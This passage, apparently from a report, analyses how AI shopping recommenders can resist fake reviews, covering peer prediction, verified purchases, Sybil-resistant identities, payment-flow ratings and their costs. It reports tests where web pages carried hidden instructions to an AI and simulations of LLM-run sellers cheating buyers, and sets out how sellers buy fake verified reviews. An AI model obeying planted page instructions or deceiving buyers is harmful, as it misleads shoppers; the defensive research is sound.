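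The test with AI-written reviews matters most for shopping. Without the rewriting step, the basic method scored GPT-4's reviews as highly as human ones. Using the item's description fixed this for conference papers, and a shop could do the same with the product listing, since a fake review often only elaborates on the listing. But the Yelp data had no descriptions, and Lu and colleagues didn't test AI-written restaurant reviews. They also leave deliberate manipulation for future work.

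The models in these tests are old (GPT-4 and Llama 2). Newer ones should make better forecasts, but they also write better fake reviews.

### When reviewers use language models too

A chatbot can coordinate reviews as the shared list does, but without any conspiracy. Suppose some buyers ask a chatbot to write their reviews without opening the box, and it praises the half of products with polished pages and criticises the rest. These buyers agree about every product, so under the many-products scheme they earn 0.5 points when matched with each other, compared with 0.125 for a pair of honest buyers.

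If polish is unrelated to quality, a copier matched with an honest buyer earns nothing. Copying therefore pays better than honesty once more than 20% of reviewers do it, and the platform is then paying people to repeat what sellers wrote on their own pages.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied this problem among people paid to label data. In one set of 10,461 questions, workers chose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4's choices were more closely related to human choices than two experts' choices were to each other, so a worker who copied GPT-4 could outscore a careful expert.

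The proposed solution is for the platform to ask a language model the same questions, then compare reviewers only across questions where the model gave the same answer. In the chatbot example, each comparison would include only products the chatbot praised or only those it criticised, so copiers would match on different products as often as on the same one. The copiers' score would fall to zero, while honest reviewers would keep their 0.125 points.

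The correction works only if the platform's model resembles the one the copiers use. If all the copiers used a different model that gave the same verdict as the platform's on 80% of products, they would still earn 0.32 points when matched with each other. Under these assumptions, honesty would earn more than copying only if the two models gave the same verdict on more than 93% of products.

The researchers simulated crowds in which up to 20% of workers copied GPT-4 and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen honest worker above a randomly chosen cheat. On the chatbot comparisons, the ordinary many-questions method scored 0.70 and the corrected one 0.85. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the ordinary method scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than guessing, and the corrected one 0.77 or less.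 On three sets of questions about offensive comments, the correction added only 0.01 to 0.02.

The simulated cheats only copied a model, but Zhang and colleagues show that reviewers who blend their own judgment with a model's may still game the payment system. They suspect that catching these reviewers would take a lot of direct checking against the truth. The tests also included no sellers. A seller that gives reviewers text about details missing from the listing could make their reviews agree in ways the platform's model wouldn't predict.

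Researchers have also used peer prediction to evaluate AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict other participants' answers, and finds that the method resists deception. The same approach could help a recommender judge sellers' AI agents, although models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

### Scoring web pages as if they were reviewers

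An AI recommender usually can't pay reviewers, because the reviews and articles it reads are on other companies' sites. But it can reward a page with visibility by using it in an answer. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a system for AI search built on this principle.

To score a page, the system drafts an answer from other pages and splits it into separate claims. The page's owner can't choose these claims because the page isn't used to write them. A language model records whether each page supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. A page's score rises when it agrees with another page about the same claim and falls when their positions match on different claims, as in the many-products scheme. The system drops pages with low scores and writes a new answer from the rest.

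Each question came with seven pages: four accurate paraphrases, a thin but correct summary, a plausible false page and a false page with hidden instructions to the AI. On one set of questions, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 72%. On another, it rose from 16% to 77%, compared with 38% from keeping only the claims that most pages supported.

They then added four pages that contradicted everything. Simple majority scoring gave these pages the highest scores, while the new system scored them near zero. With the new system, 74% of answers were correct, against under 10% with majority scoring. Scoring the pages cost about seven cents a question at the prices of the small Gemini model they used, and a search company could limit scoring to a sample of questions.

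The system did less well on real web pages. In a test with 43 questions, it raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 66%. The pages with hidden instructions scored well below the rest, but the plainly false pages scored 0.047 on average, about the same as the lowest-scoring of the four accurate pages, at 0.049. The method caught hidden instructions more reliably than ordinary lies, which are what most sellers would publish.

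In the main experiment, five of the seven pages were correct, but if false pages that tell the same story outnumber accurate ones of similar quality, the scoring formula ranks the false ones higher. False pages are unlikely to outnumber accurate ones for a famous product with hundreds of independent reviews, but a vendor network can easily publish more articles about an obscure office chair than honest reviewers do. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to agreement with sources that have a good record, which would help if the record is hard to fake.

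The system also scores whole pages. A page about deodorants could earn a place in the answer by repeating well-known facts about aluminium and sweat that every other page agrees on. Its one false claim, that an unknown brand works best, might then appear in the answer too, because no other page mentions the brand.

Miller and colleagues can raise their payments to exceed a bribe, but a page's reward can't exceed the value of appearing in the answer. If a vendor pays a publisher $250 to add a client's name, the recommender can't raise its own offer in response. Jiang and colleagues' model doesn't include such side payments, so its guarantee of honesty doesn't extend to publishers who take them.

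### Where buyers are software

The method looks strongest where experiences are clear-cut, such as when a data-gathering tool either returns the answer or doesn't. Suppose half the tools in a market work 92% of the time, like the best Amazon tool in the Toolflation experiment, and the rest never work. After one failed call, the chance that a peer's call succeeds is 7%, and after a success it is 92%. Lying about a failure then lowers a reviewer's expected score by 1.45 points, so offsetting a $10 bribe takes a scale of about $7 per point, not $78.

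AI agents that buy such tools could report their results automatically, and they would have no reason to hurry or to be polite. Their reports would be misleading only if agents running on the same model misjudged the same output, for example by accepting a well-formatted answer with the wrong price.

But when results are this clear, the platform may not need peer prediction. Miller and colleagues note that a platform able to check quality itself can compare reports with what it finds, and an AI company whose agents make thousands of purchases already has the results in its records. It can't record whether earbuds hurt after an hour, so it still depends on what people tell it about products like that.

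## The case for counting only verified purchases

A recommender that relies on people's opinions of a pair of earbuds can at least require that those people bought the earbuds. Marketplaces such as Amazon label some reviews as verified purchases, which means they have a record of the transaction. The label doesn't prove that a review is honest, but it sets a minimum price for a fake, because each one requires a purchase. Anyone with a chatbot can write a thousand unverified reviews for almost nothing.

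### What one fake verified review costs

Sellers usually get these reviews by recruiting a buyer, who orders the product at full price, posts five stars and then gets the money back privately. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) calculates what this costs the seller. The marketplace passes most of the price on to the seller, so the seller loses only the product, any payment to the reviewer, and the marketplace fees, taxes and PayPal fees.

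The table applies their formula to two pairs of earbuds that each sell for $25, one cheaper to make than the other. It uses their tax and PayPal rates and a 15% marketplace commission, and adds an assumed $4 for shipping, which their formula leaves out.

| | Cheaper pair | Better pair |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace commission | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| Sales tax | $1.64 | $1.64 |
| PayPal fee | $0.73 | $0.73 |
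| Shipping | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Making the earbuds | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| **Cost of one fake review** | **$15.12** | **$20.12** |
| Profit on one real sale | $12.25 | $7.25 |
| Extra real sales that pay for the fake | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Most sellers paid reviewers nothing beyond the refund. About 15% of the products came with an extra payment, which averaged $6.24.

Sellers with thin margins need many more extra sales to pay for a fake review. He et al. give the example of a $25 product that costs $20 to make, which needs 8.1 extra sales to pay for one fake review at an 8% commission. At a 15% commission, it would need about 21.

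A seller can also pay less than the floor. If it buys its own goods through accounts it controls and keeps them, it pays only commission, tax and shipping, which total $9.39 for either pair. If it first cuts the price to $5 for a day, the total falls to $5.08. A marketplace could prevent this discounting by ignoring reviews from heavily discounted purchases, but that would also exclude reviews from honest bargain hunters.

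### Which fakes the floor stops

Suppose the cheaper pair has 45 honest reviews that average 4.2 stars. Its maker needs 27 five-star fakes to raise the average to 4.5. These cost $408, which 34 extra sales would cover. With 450 honest reviews, the maker would need 270 fakes, and it would take 334 extra sales to cover their cost. The floor therefore protects products with many reviews much better than obscure ones, for which a recommender has the least other evidence.

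It also stops gaming only when the gain is small. Getting onto the short list in an AI answer can be worth far more than 34 sales. If a better rating brought the cheaper pair 1,000 extra sales a year, the maker would earn $12,250 from the $408 it spent.

A minimum price could still help if bad sellers had to pay more than good ones, but both pay $9.39. When the seller gives the product away, the minimum is lower for the cheaper pair. Its maker needs 34 extra sales to pay for its 27 fakes, while the maker of the better pair needs 75. A product that is cheap to make isn't always worse, but He and colleagues expect fakes to be most profitable for low-quality products with large markups.

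The floor also does not reduce what sellers waste. In the contest among five sellers for a $100,000 prize, each spent $16,000. If sellers spend that money on fake reviews, and each one's share of the prize equals its share of the fakes, then each spends $16,000 whether a fake costs $1 or $16. But at $16 each seller buys only 1,000 fakes instead of 16,000, so honest reviews have far fewer to outweigh.

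Verification works best against attacks on rivals. A seller that wants to post a verified one-star review of a competitor has to buy the competitor's product, which costs $26.64 with tax, and the competitor keeps the profit. He et al. add that damaging one rival also helps that rival's other competitors, so the attacker gets only part of the benefit. The attack becomes cheap again if the buyer can return the product for a refund and leave the review up. But if a marketplace removed the verified label after every return, reviews from the unhappiest honest buyers would stop counting too.

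### Hotels and restaurants

The best field evidence for a purchase requirement comes from hotels. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared Expedia and TripAdvisor as they stood in October 2011. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, while TripAdvisor accepted reviews from anyone.

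The researchers couldn't tell which individual reviews were fake, so they checked whether hotels' reviews differed between sites in the way the hotels' incentives would predict. An independent hotel with a small owner keeps the whole gain from a fake review and risks only its own reputation, while a company that owns dozens of hotels risks the reputation of all of them if one gets caught. If hotels were posting fakes, the small independents should have better reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours should have worse ones.

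Both patterns appeared across 2,931 hotels in midsized and large US cities. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them with five stars and 30 with one or two. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel next door to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour.

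The negative reviews are more convincing evidence than the positive ones. TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's do, and when the researchers allowed for differences in taste between the ten largest chains, the extra praise for independents was no longer statistically significant. It is harder to see why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel because of who owns the hotel next door. When the researchers replaced Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site, the pattern held but some of the effects were smaller.

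These figures measure how many more fakes some hotels had than others, so they don't show how many fakes there were in all or that Expedia had none. They also can't separate the effect of having to pay for a booking from the effect of being identifiable. Expedia reviewers had to pay by credit card, which let the site identify them, and Mayzlin and colleagues treat the risk of exposure as the main deterrent for sellers. A verification scheme that kept buyers anonymous might therefore deter fewer fakes.

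The purchase requirement may also have reduced the number of reviews on Expedia. Hotels had about a third as many reviews there as on TripAdvisor, though TripAdvisor was also more focused on reviews. Dellarocas, who used a model to show when manipulation can help buyers, recommended both raising the cost of each fake review and getting more honest people to take part. A purchase requirement makes fakes more expensive but somewhat reduces honest participation.

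Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, where reviewers don't need to prove that they ate at the restaurant. As a stand-in for fraud, they used the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to have them. Restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable suspicious reviews.

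A filter makes mistakes, but Luca and Zervas found consistent results when they studied businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting. The businesses with the most reason to cheat were therefore those with few reviews. Under a purchase requirement, faking reviews would also cost these businesses the least.

### Fake reviews with real purchases behind them

Some Amazon sellers accept the cost of faking verified purchases. Sherry He and colleagues found that sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. On an average day in the spring and summer of 2019, there were about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. That comes to some 13,000 requests a day, though sellers probably posted the same request in several groups.

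Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had posted reviews before, and encouraged long reviews with photos. Because Amazon might notice a direct link to the product, they told recruits which words to search for, so that the purchase looked like ordinary shopping. Every review then carried the verified purchase label, although many reviewers hadn't used the product or even opened the box. US and UK rules on fake reviews prohibit such deals.

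From October 2019 to June 2020, the researchers' assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting this way. The median price was $24, close to the price of the earbuds in the example. Almost none were from well-known brands, but few were struggling. They had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier campaigns may have raised the 4.4 average.

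After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews each week roughly doubled, rising by about seven, and ratings rose by 0.08 stars on average. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but products kept their better sales ranks and search positions for longer. Once sellers stopped recruiting, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, most of all for new products and those with few reviews. These one-star reviews focused more on poor quality than those of competing products did, which suggests that buyers had expected something better.

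These are before-and-after comparisons, and sellers tended to start recruiting reviewers when sales were already falling. The published version of the paper, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews to show that manipulation had a large causal effect on sales.

Amazon eventually deleted about a third of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, while the median campaign lasted six days. An AI recommender could partly make up for the delay by not counting a review until it had been up for several months. That would remove most of the quick gain, but would also leave the recommender with no reviews to use for new products.

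The hotel and Amazon evidence is consistent if verification mainly removes casual and anonymous fake reviews. Verification worked less well once sellers had organized a market that supplied real buyers at a known price.

### Why the text of a review isn't enough

Without verification, a platform would have to recognise fake reviews by reading them. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this. They asked 288 British adults to tell 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products from 25 that ChatGPT o1 had written to look human, typos included. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

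Seven leading models from early 2025 scored between 35.6% and 50% on the same task. Their main error was labelling fake reviews as real. They identified 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people. Grok 3 labelled all 50 reviews as real, and ChatGPT o1 identified almost none of the fakes it had written. The models mistook longer fakes for real reviews more often.

The test was small, covering fifty reviews of one kind of product, and it used models that are now old and had not been trained for the task. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a specially trained detector did well, but also work in which detectors failed on text from unfamiliar models. Platforms face that situation whenever a new model comes out.

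Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to mass-produced fraud unless they rest on trustworthy purchase verification. Even a fake that reads like a real review has to come from an account and a payment, which leave traces that better writing can't remove. AI also makes verified fakes easier, since recruits no longer have to write the long reviews sellers want, but it doesn't reduce the commission or shipping costs.

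### A badge anyone can type

Even a perfect verification system covers only part of what an AI recommender reads, because blog posts, forum threads and "best of" lists have no purchase record. In the audit that sorted sources by type, independent media supplied most of the citations when users were still weighing their options. A recommender that counted only verified purchases would exclude paid placements, but also a magazine's test of borrowed earbuds and an owner's Reddit post about the same model.

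An AI recommender could let only reviews from verified purchases affect a product's rating and use other pages for facts such as battery life. That would protect the rating, but a seller could still pay for praise in an article, and would have more reason to do so once fake reviews became expensive.

A second weakness is that a seller can copy the words "verified purchase" onto its own page, like any other badge. Researchers don't seem to have tested how models treat copied labels, but Buecheler and colleagues tested a similar unchecked claim by adding a sentence about past customers to one of two matched pairs of headphones. The table shows how much more that pair could cost before the model stopped preferring it.

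| Number of customers in the sentence | Price premium, GPT-4o | Price premium, Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Over 10,000 | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Over 100,000 | 21.4% | 8.0% |

The two stronger sentences also called the product a best-seller, so the number explains only part of the rise. But a seller can add a zero for free, and on GPT-4o the step from 1,000 to 10,000 customers was worth about $15 on a $130 pair. Most of the sentences had little effect on Jev, a newer kind of model that outputs a probability for each choice instead of text, but it accepted a 15% higher price for the strongest one. Buecheler and colleagues caution that their sentences were plausible but unverified, and that a real system would need to check claims against the facts.

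### How a recommender could check the record

A recommender could check a purchase without relying on the seller by using a data feed from the marketplace, a signed receipt attached to the review, or the record of a purchase made through the assistant itself.

A marketplace feed would give recommenders reviews directly from the company that took the order. To be useful, it would need to include the price paid and any refund made through the marketplace. It would also need to report deletions, so that recommenders don't keep using reviews the marketplace has removed. The feed would still not include the private PayPal refunds in He and colleagues' study.

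The product feeds that ChatGPT uses in 2026 don't fill this role, since many come from sellers and OpenAI doesn't verify the reviews it shows. A large marketplace would be a better source because it holds the order records of many competing sellers. But it has mixed motives, since it collects $3.75 in commission on every fake purchase of the earbuds, and He and colleagues point out that platforms may profit from fakes that raise sales.

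A signed receipt would let any site check that a review is backed by a purchase. When a shopper pays, the marketplace or payment company would issue a digital receipt showing the product and date, and sign it with a secret key. The shopper would attach the receipt to a review. A recommender could then use the signer's public key to check that nobody had forged or altered the receipt, and reject any receipt that had already been used. The buyer's name could stay hidden.

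The value of a signed receipt depends on who signs it. A shop that signs its own receipts can issue them for sales that never happened. A payment company's signature is harder to abuse, but a seller can pay itself through its own online shop, where it owes no marketplace commission and doesn't have to ship anything. At the PayPal rate above, a $25 sale to itself would cost $0.73 plus any sales tax. Most of the minimum cost of a fake sale in the earbud example comes from the marketplace and the delivery, so accepting receipts that prove only payment would remove most of the protection.

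Receipts of this kind don't seem to be in general use for reviews, though some of the necessary connections exist. Under the shopping protocol that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, an assistant passes an order to a merchant, which charges the customer through its existing payment provider and delivers the goods. Google launched a similar protocol in the same month, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. The payment provider could sign a receipt for the shopper, but rival assistants would have to accept the same format.

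Purchases through the assistant would give the AI company its own evidence, and for a while it seemed that they would become possible on a large scale. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, and that December OpenAI (2025) announced that users could fill a grocery basket from Instacart and pay without leaving the chat. Within six months of launching Instant Checkout, OpenAI had closed it, with only about 12 merchants ever live, according to The Keyword. It now sends shoppers to the retailer's own checkout.

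Shoppers have shown little interest in buying through AI assistants. A Walmart executive said the conversion rate was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to Walmart's site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* reported that buying something was the least common use of AI answer engines in a March 2026 survey of adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly use them. When the sale moves to the retailer's site, the assistant may have a record of the user's click on a product but not of the purchase or return.

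A company with its own purchase records could do more than check reviews, because it could choose which buyers to ask. Recruits always post a review, while most honest buyers never do. If one honest buyer in ten posts, the 45 honest reviews of the cheaper earbuds represent 450 buyers, and 27 recruits are enough to lift the rating to 4.5. If the company instead asked a random sample of all buyers, and they answered, recruits would count only in proportion to their share of buyers. The maker would need 270 recruits, at a cost of about $4,080 instead of $408. AI companies mostly lack the records to do this for consumer goods, but a marketplace could start with the records it already has.

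## The case for making identities expensive

Asking a random sample of buyers works only if the accounts in the sample belong to different people. On many online markets a new account is free, which undermines reputation in two ways. A seller that cheats can abandon its bad record and return under another name. One party can also run dozens of accounts that praise each other. Computer scientists call these accounts Sybil identities. A platform can respond by charging for new accounts or by giving them little trust, but both measures also burden honest newcomers.

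### Why newcomers have to pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a simple game to study sellers who start over under new names. In each round, players pair off at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Two players who cooperate earn 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 points and the victim loses 1, while two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, and after every round some players leave and new ones replace them.

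If names are permanent, players can keep each other honest by cheating anyone who cheated in the last round and cooperating with everyone else. But if new names are free and players trust newcomers, someone can cheat in every round under a new name and always earn 2 points.

To stop players from cheating and then returning under new identities, established players can cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". If a tenth of the players leave each round in a large market, established players have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time to make a fresh start unprofitable. The group then earns about 5% less than it would if everyone cooperated.

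Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than having newcomers give up points to established players. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that they won't cheat and start again under a new identity. Transferring points is the least wasteful way to create that gap, because any other punishment destroys points. If all players followed grim trigger instead, newcomers would not have to give up points, but a single mistake or one troublemaker would end cooperation across the whole market.

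Real markets also make newcomers accept worse terms. New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices, and when strangers traded Magic: The Gathering cards, the one without a reputation had to send a card first. An AI recommender does the same whenever it ranks a new shop below an equally good one with a longer record.

### Entry fees and permanent names

A fee for each name is hard to set, though it looks fairer because nobody has to put up with being cheated. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, rich players mind a fee only one-hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating gains a player 1 point, so the fee has to reach 100 points to deter the rich. Poor players then never join, because a player can earn only about 10 points in ten rounds. Similarly, a $500 registration fee would trouble a one-person soap maker much more than a company that already pays a GEO agency.

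Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each person can get only once. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and signs one pseudonym for them per market, using encryption that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. Players then refuse to trust anyone without a signed name. Newcomers owe no dues, because a cheat can't escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

This suits reviewers better than sellers, because one person may have good reasons to own several companies. It also wouldn't stop paid reviews, because the recruits that He and colleagues studied were real people.

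### A seller that keeps starting again

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all run by language models. One dishonest operator controlled three, six or nine of the seller accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. Each seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the operator closed the account and opened a new one with a starting rating of 0.8.

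With three accounts, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. That is a small share for three-quarters of the accounts, so the buyers avoided many of the bad cars. They also bought less, with bids falling from about ten per round to six, though some of that fall was unavoidable because only three honest sellers remained.

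Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the operator's accounts dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't consistently act on the difference. When the researchers told buyers to be sceptical, for example by comparing a car's price with its claimed condition, the share of an operator with six accounts fell by about 30%.

The operator gained by restarting because a new account looked much better than one with a record of cheating. If new accounts started at 0.3, the operator would gain nothing by opening one, but an honest new seller would look as bad as a cheat about to abandon an account.

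### When a good name is worth cashing in

The more trusted a name is, the more tempting it is to abandon. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital that an AI agent can either keep earning from or cash in. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which raises both its honest income and the amount it can steal in a single theft.

Suppose customers entrust an agent with $10,000 a month. It earns a 5% fee if it is honest and could keep 60% of the money by cheating, so cheating brings in $5,500 more that month. If the agent then restarts under a new name at no cost and gradually wins back its business over a year, it loses about $3,000 in fees. It still comes out about $2,500 ahead, so a new name would have to cost at least that much to keep it honest.

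An agent one-tenth the size needs a deterrent of $250. If every name cost $2,500, that smaller agent would have to save all its fees for more than four years to afford one. Customers could instead be slower to trust new names. If a restarted agent needed 22 months to recover its business, the lost fees would cancel the gain from cheating, but an honest newcomer would have to wait just as long to build its business.

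An agent that cheats sometimes does better by keeping its old name. If a platform only averages one bad rating into a long record, the agent keeps most of its business. Gatta and colleagues therefore stress the need to tie misconduct to the name the agent used. They also consider stakes that rise with the amount entrusted to the agent, which match the temptation to cheat better than a fixed price for a name.

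### A public register with nearly free names

Markets for AI agents show what happens when names cost almost nothing. ERC-8004 is a standard for registers on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can list an AI agent on a register, and anyone else can rate it. The first register went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every listing and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

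The register's only safeguard is that owners can't rate their own agents, and an owner can get around it by opening a second account. The standard summary score is a plain average, a rating can be almost any number, and submitting one costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Even if each rating were capped at 100, one more top rating would lift the typical agent's average past 90.

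| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers that look coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Base, the typical agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times what it would cost to fake its score.

Xiong's team looked for coordinated reviewers by grouping those whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This evidence is circumstantial, since one exchange or platform could fund accounts for many unrelated people. But reviewers in the largest groups also gave agent after agent the same scores with the same labels, as a script would. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no proof that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

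The suspicious ratings weren't all favorable. Removing them lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, among agents that still had other ratings.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or something similar, and limiting the influence of each funding source. A median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the result, but it fails once false accounts supply more than half of the ratings, and on Base the suspicious reviewers supplied 92.6%.

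### Why a ranking can't treat all accounts alike

A better formula wouldn't have protected the register if it still judged accounts only by the pattern of ratings between them. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no such ranking can resist false accounts. The paper calls these rankings symmetric, because swapping the names on the accounts doesn't change the scores.

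Suppose three real buyers have praised Oak, a maker of office chairs, and have also rated several other sellers. Pine, which makes worse chairs, creates fake copies of all these buyers and sellers. The copies post the same ratings as the originals, with Pine in Oak's place. The two networks are identical, so a symmetric ranking must give Pine and Oak the same score. An extra rule, such as counting only buyers who have rated many sellers, doesn't help, because the copied buyers meet it too.

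A ranking can resist this attack if it measures how each business is connected to an account the user already trusts. If a shopper knows that one of Oak's three buyers is real, Oak is connected to the shopper and Pine is not, however many accounts Pine creates. Cheng and Friedman set out conditions under which rankings based on such connections, or on how much trust can flow along them, are safe from false accounts.

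### Rating a seller by the flow of payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to online services that AI agents buy. Its data covers 66 million payments, totaling $6.1 million, made from March to August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for a web service when requesting it. The typical payment was one cent. The method treats each payment as a link between a buyer and a service, so it needs no reviews.

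Suppose Maya's agent needs a weather service. It has never used one, but it has paid $4 to a map service that two other agents also use.

| | Paid to the map service | Paid to the weather service |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's agent | $4 | – |
| Agent 1 | $8 | $8 |
| Agent 2 | $1 | $1 |

The rating treats each amount as the width of a pipe:

1. It starts with the services that Maya's agent already pays, here the map service.
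2. It finds other agents that pay those services.
3. It finds what else those agents pay for, here the weather service.
4. It calculates how much could flow from Maya's agent to the weather service through all the pipes together.

The first pipe is only $4 wide, so the weather service is rated 4. Ramji and colleagues prefer a version that multiplies this width by the number of other agents that pay both services, because several customers are better evidence than one. With two such agents, the width becomes $8 and the rating rises to 8.

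Suppose a cheat launches a fake weather service and has 1,000 false agents pay it $1,000 each. The money returns to the cheat, so this costs only transaction fees. But the false agents have no connection to Maya's agent until they pay the map service, which keeps the money. If they spend $3 there in total, the pipes from the map service to the false agents have a combined width of $3. Anything that reaches the fake service has to pass through those pipes, so its rating can't exceed 3. Mathematicians call a set of pipes like this a cut, and the cheat can widen it only by spending money that doesn't come back.

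### What it costs to fake

Ramji's team tested the method on 813 agents that paid an established service for the first time in the month after the test data ended. They checked how often each rule had ranked that service first, then calculated how much a cheat would have to spend to put a fake service at or near the top of all 813 lists.

| Ranking rule | How often it ranked the agent's actual choice first | Cost of first place for a fake | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
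|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a supplier with the agent | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The usual similarity rule, collaborative filtering, counts buyers who share a supplier. The flow rating predicted choices about as well and cost 23 times as much to fake. The $8,259 is 20% of the total the 813 agents had spent.

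Protection is weaker when a recommender takes the top 25 services and then chooses among them by their descriptions, because a place on that list costs only $554. It is also weak for the largest buyer, the most valuable target. That buyer had spent $12,612, and a cheat could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that.

### What the flow rating misses

The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used in most of these payments. Circle stands to gain if payment records become the normal way to judge sellers.

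The cost of an attack depends on whether the buyer's existing suppliers are honest. If the cheat owned the map service, it would get back whatever its false agents paid. A supplier could also secretly return most of the money, as Amazon sellers do when they refund recruited reviewers. A patient cheat might run a cheap, good service for a year and then use its customers' trust to promote a bad one.

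The test also measured the cost of only one fake service at a time. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) warn in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that even if a flow measure stops every false account from outscoring its owner, the owner can still profit by creating many accounts that each collect some trust. Once a cheat's false agents have paid the map service, they can pay ten fake weather services almost as cheaply as one, and all ten get the same rating. If a recommender listed five options, one operator could fill all five places for little more than the cost of taking first place.

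Payments also measure use rather than quality. Every sale of the useless contact database in the Toolflation experiment would have counted as a link. Repeat purchases are better evidence, but about half of the buyer–service pairs in Ramji's data involved a single payment, which could just as easily have been a failed trial. When the researchers counted the separate days on which an agent had paid a service, the rating put the right service first for 25.5% of agents. A cheat can fake that record too, but has to wait a day for each visit.

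The method suits markets where software buys often and the payments are public. An assistant recommending earbuds rarely has payment records. Payment histories were sparse even among AI agents. Of the 136,646 buyers in the test data, only 3,656 bought anything in the following month.

### Who pays for expensive names

Under the flow rating, a new service has no rating until an agent that shares a supplier with the buyer tries it. An honest newcomer's quickest way to get a rating would be to copy the cheat's method and pay the same price.

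*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that starts from a set of trusted accounts. The official way for a new seller to join is to pay one of them for its first link. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount honest agents could lose stayed within a fixed limit. But whoever picks the trusted accounts has great power over who can sell. Approving an ordinary payment also costs about $0.04 to $0.21, several times the typical one-cent payment on x402.

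An AI recommender could limit the harm to newcomers by charging no more for a name than the initial trust is worth. Suppose it gives each new shop 20 trial recommendations worth $5 each. A cheat that restarts after every trial collects $100 each time, so a name has to cost at least $100 to make this unprofitable. The web domain behind the fake deodorant cost only $11.25. An honest newcomer pays the same $100, earns it back during the trial and then keeps the customers it has won. A shorter trial would allow a lower price, but the recommender would learn less about the shop. Shops that can't raise the money in advance, or whose products take longer to evaluate, would still lose out.

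Established sellers would prefer a higher price, because they already have their names and every newcomer that can't afford one leaves them more of the recommendations. The well-known skincare brand would gain from a fee that kept out all nine rivals, honest or not.

A high price for new identities also makes old ones worth buying. A listing on an ERC-8004 register is a token that its owner can sell, so a cheat that finds a new identity too expensive can look for an old one with a good record.

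## The case for costly signals and forfeitable bonds

A fee for a new account costs an honest newcomer and a cheat the same. A recommender would learn more from a payment that only good sellers find worth making. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when a signal has this property, using the example of job applicants whose ability employers can't see.

### When a signal tells sellers apart

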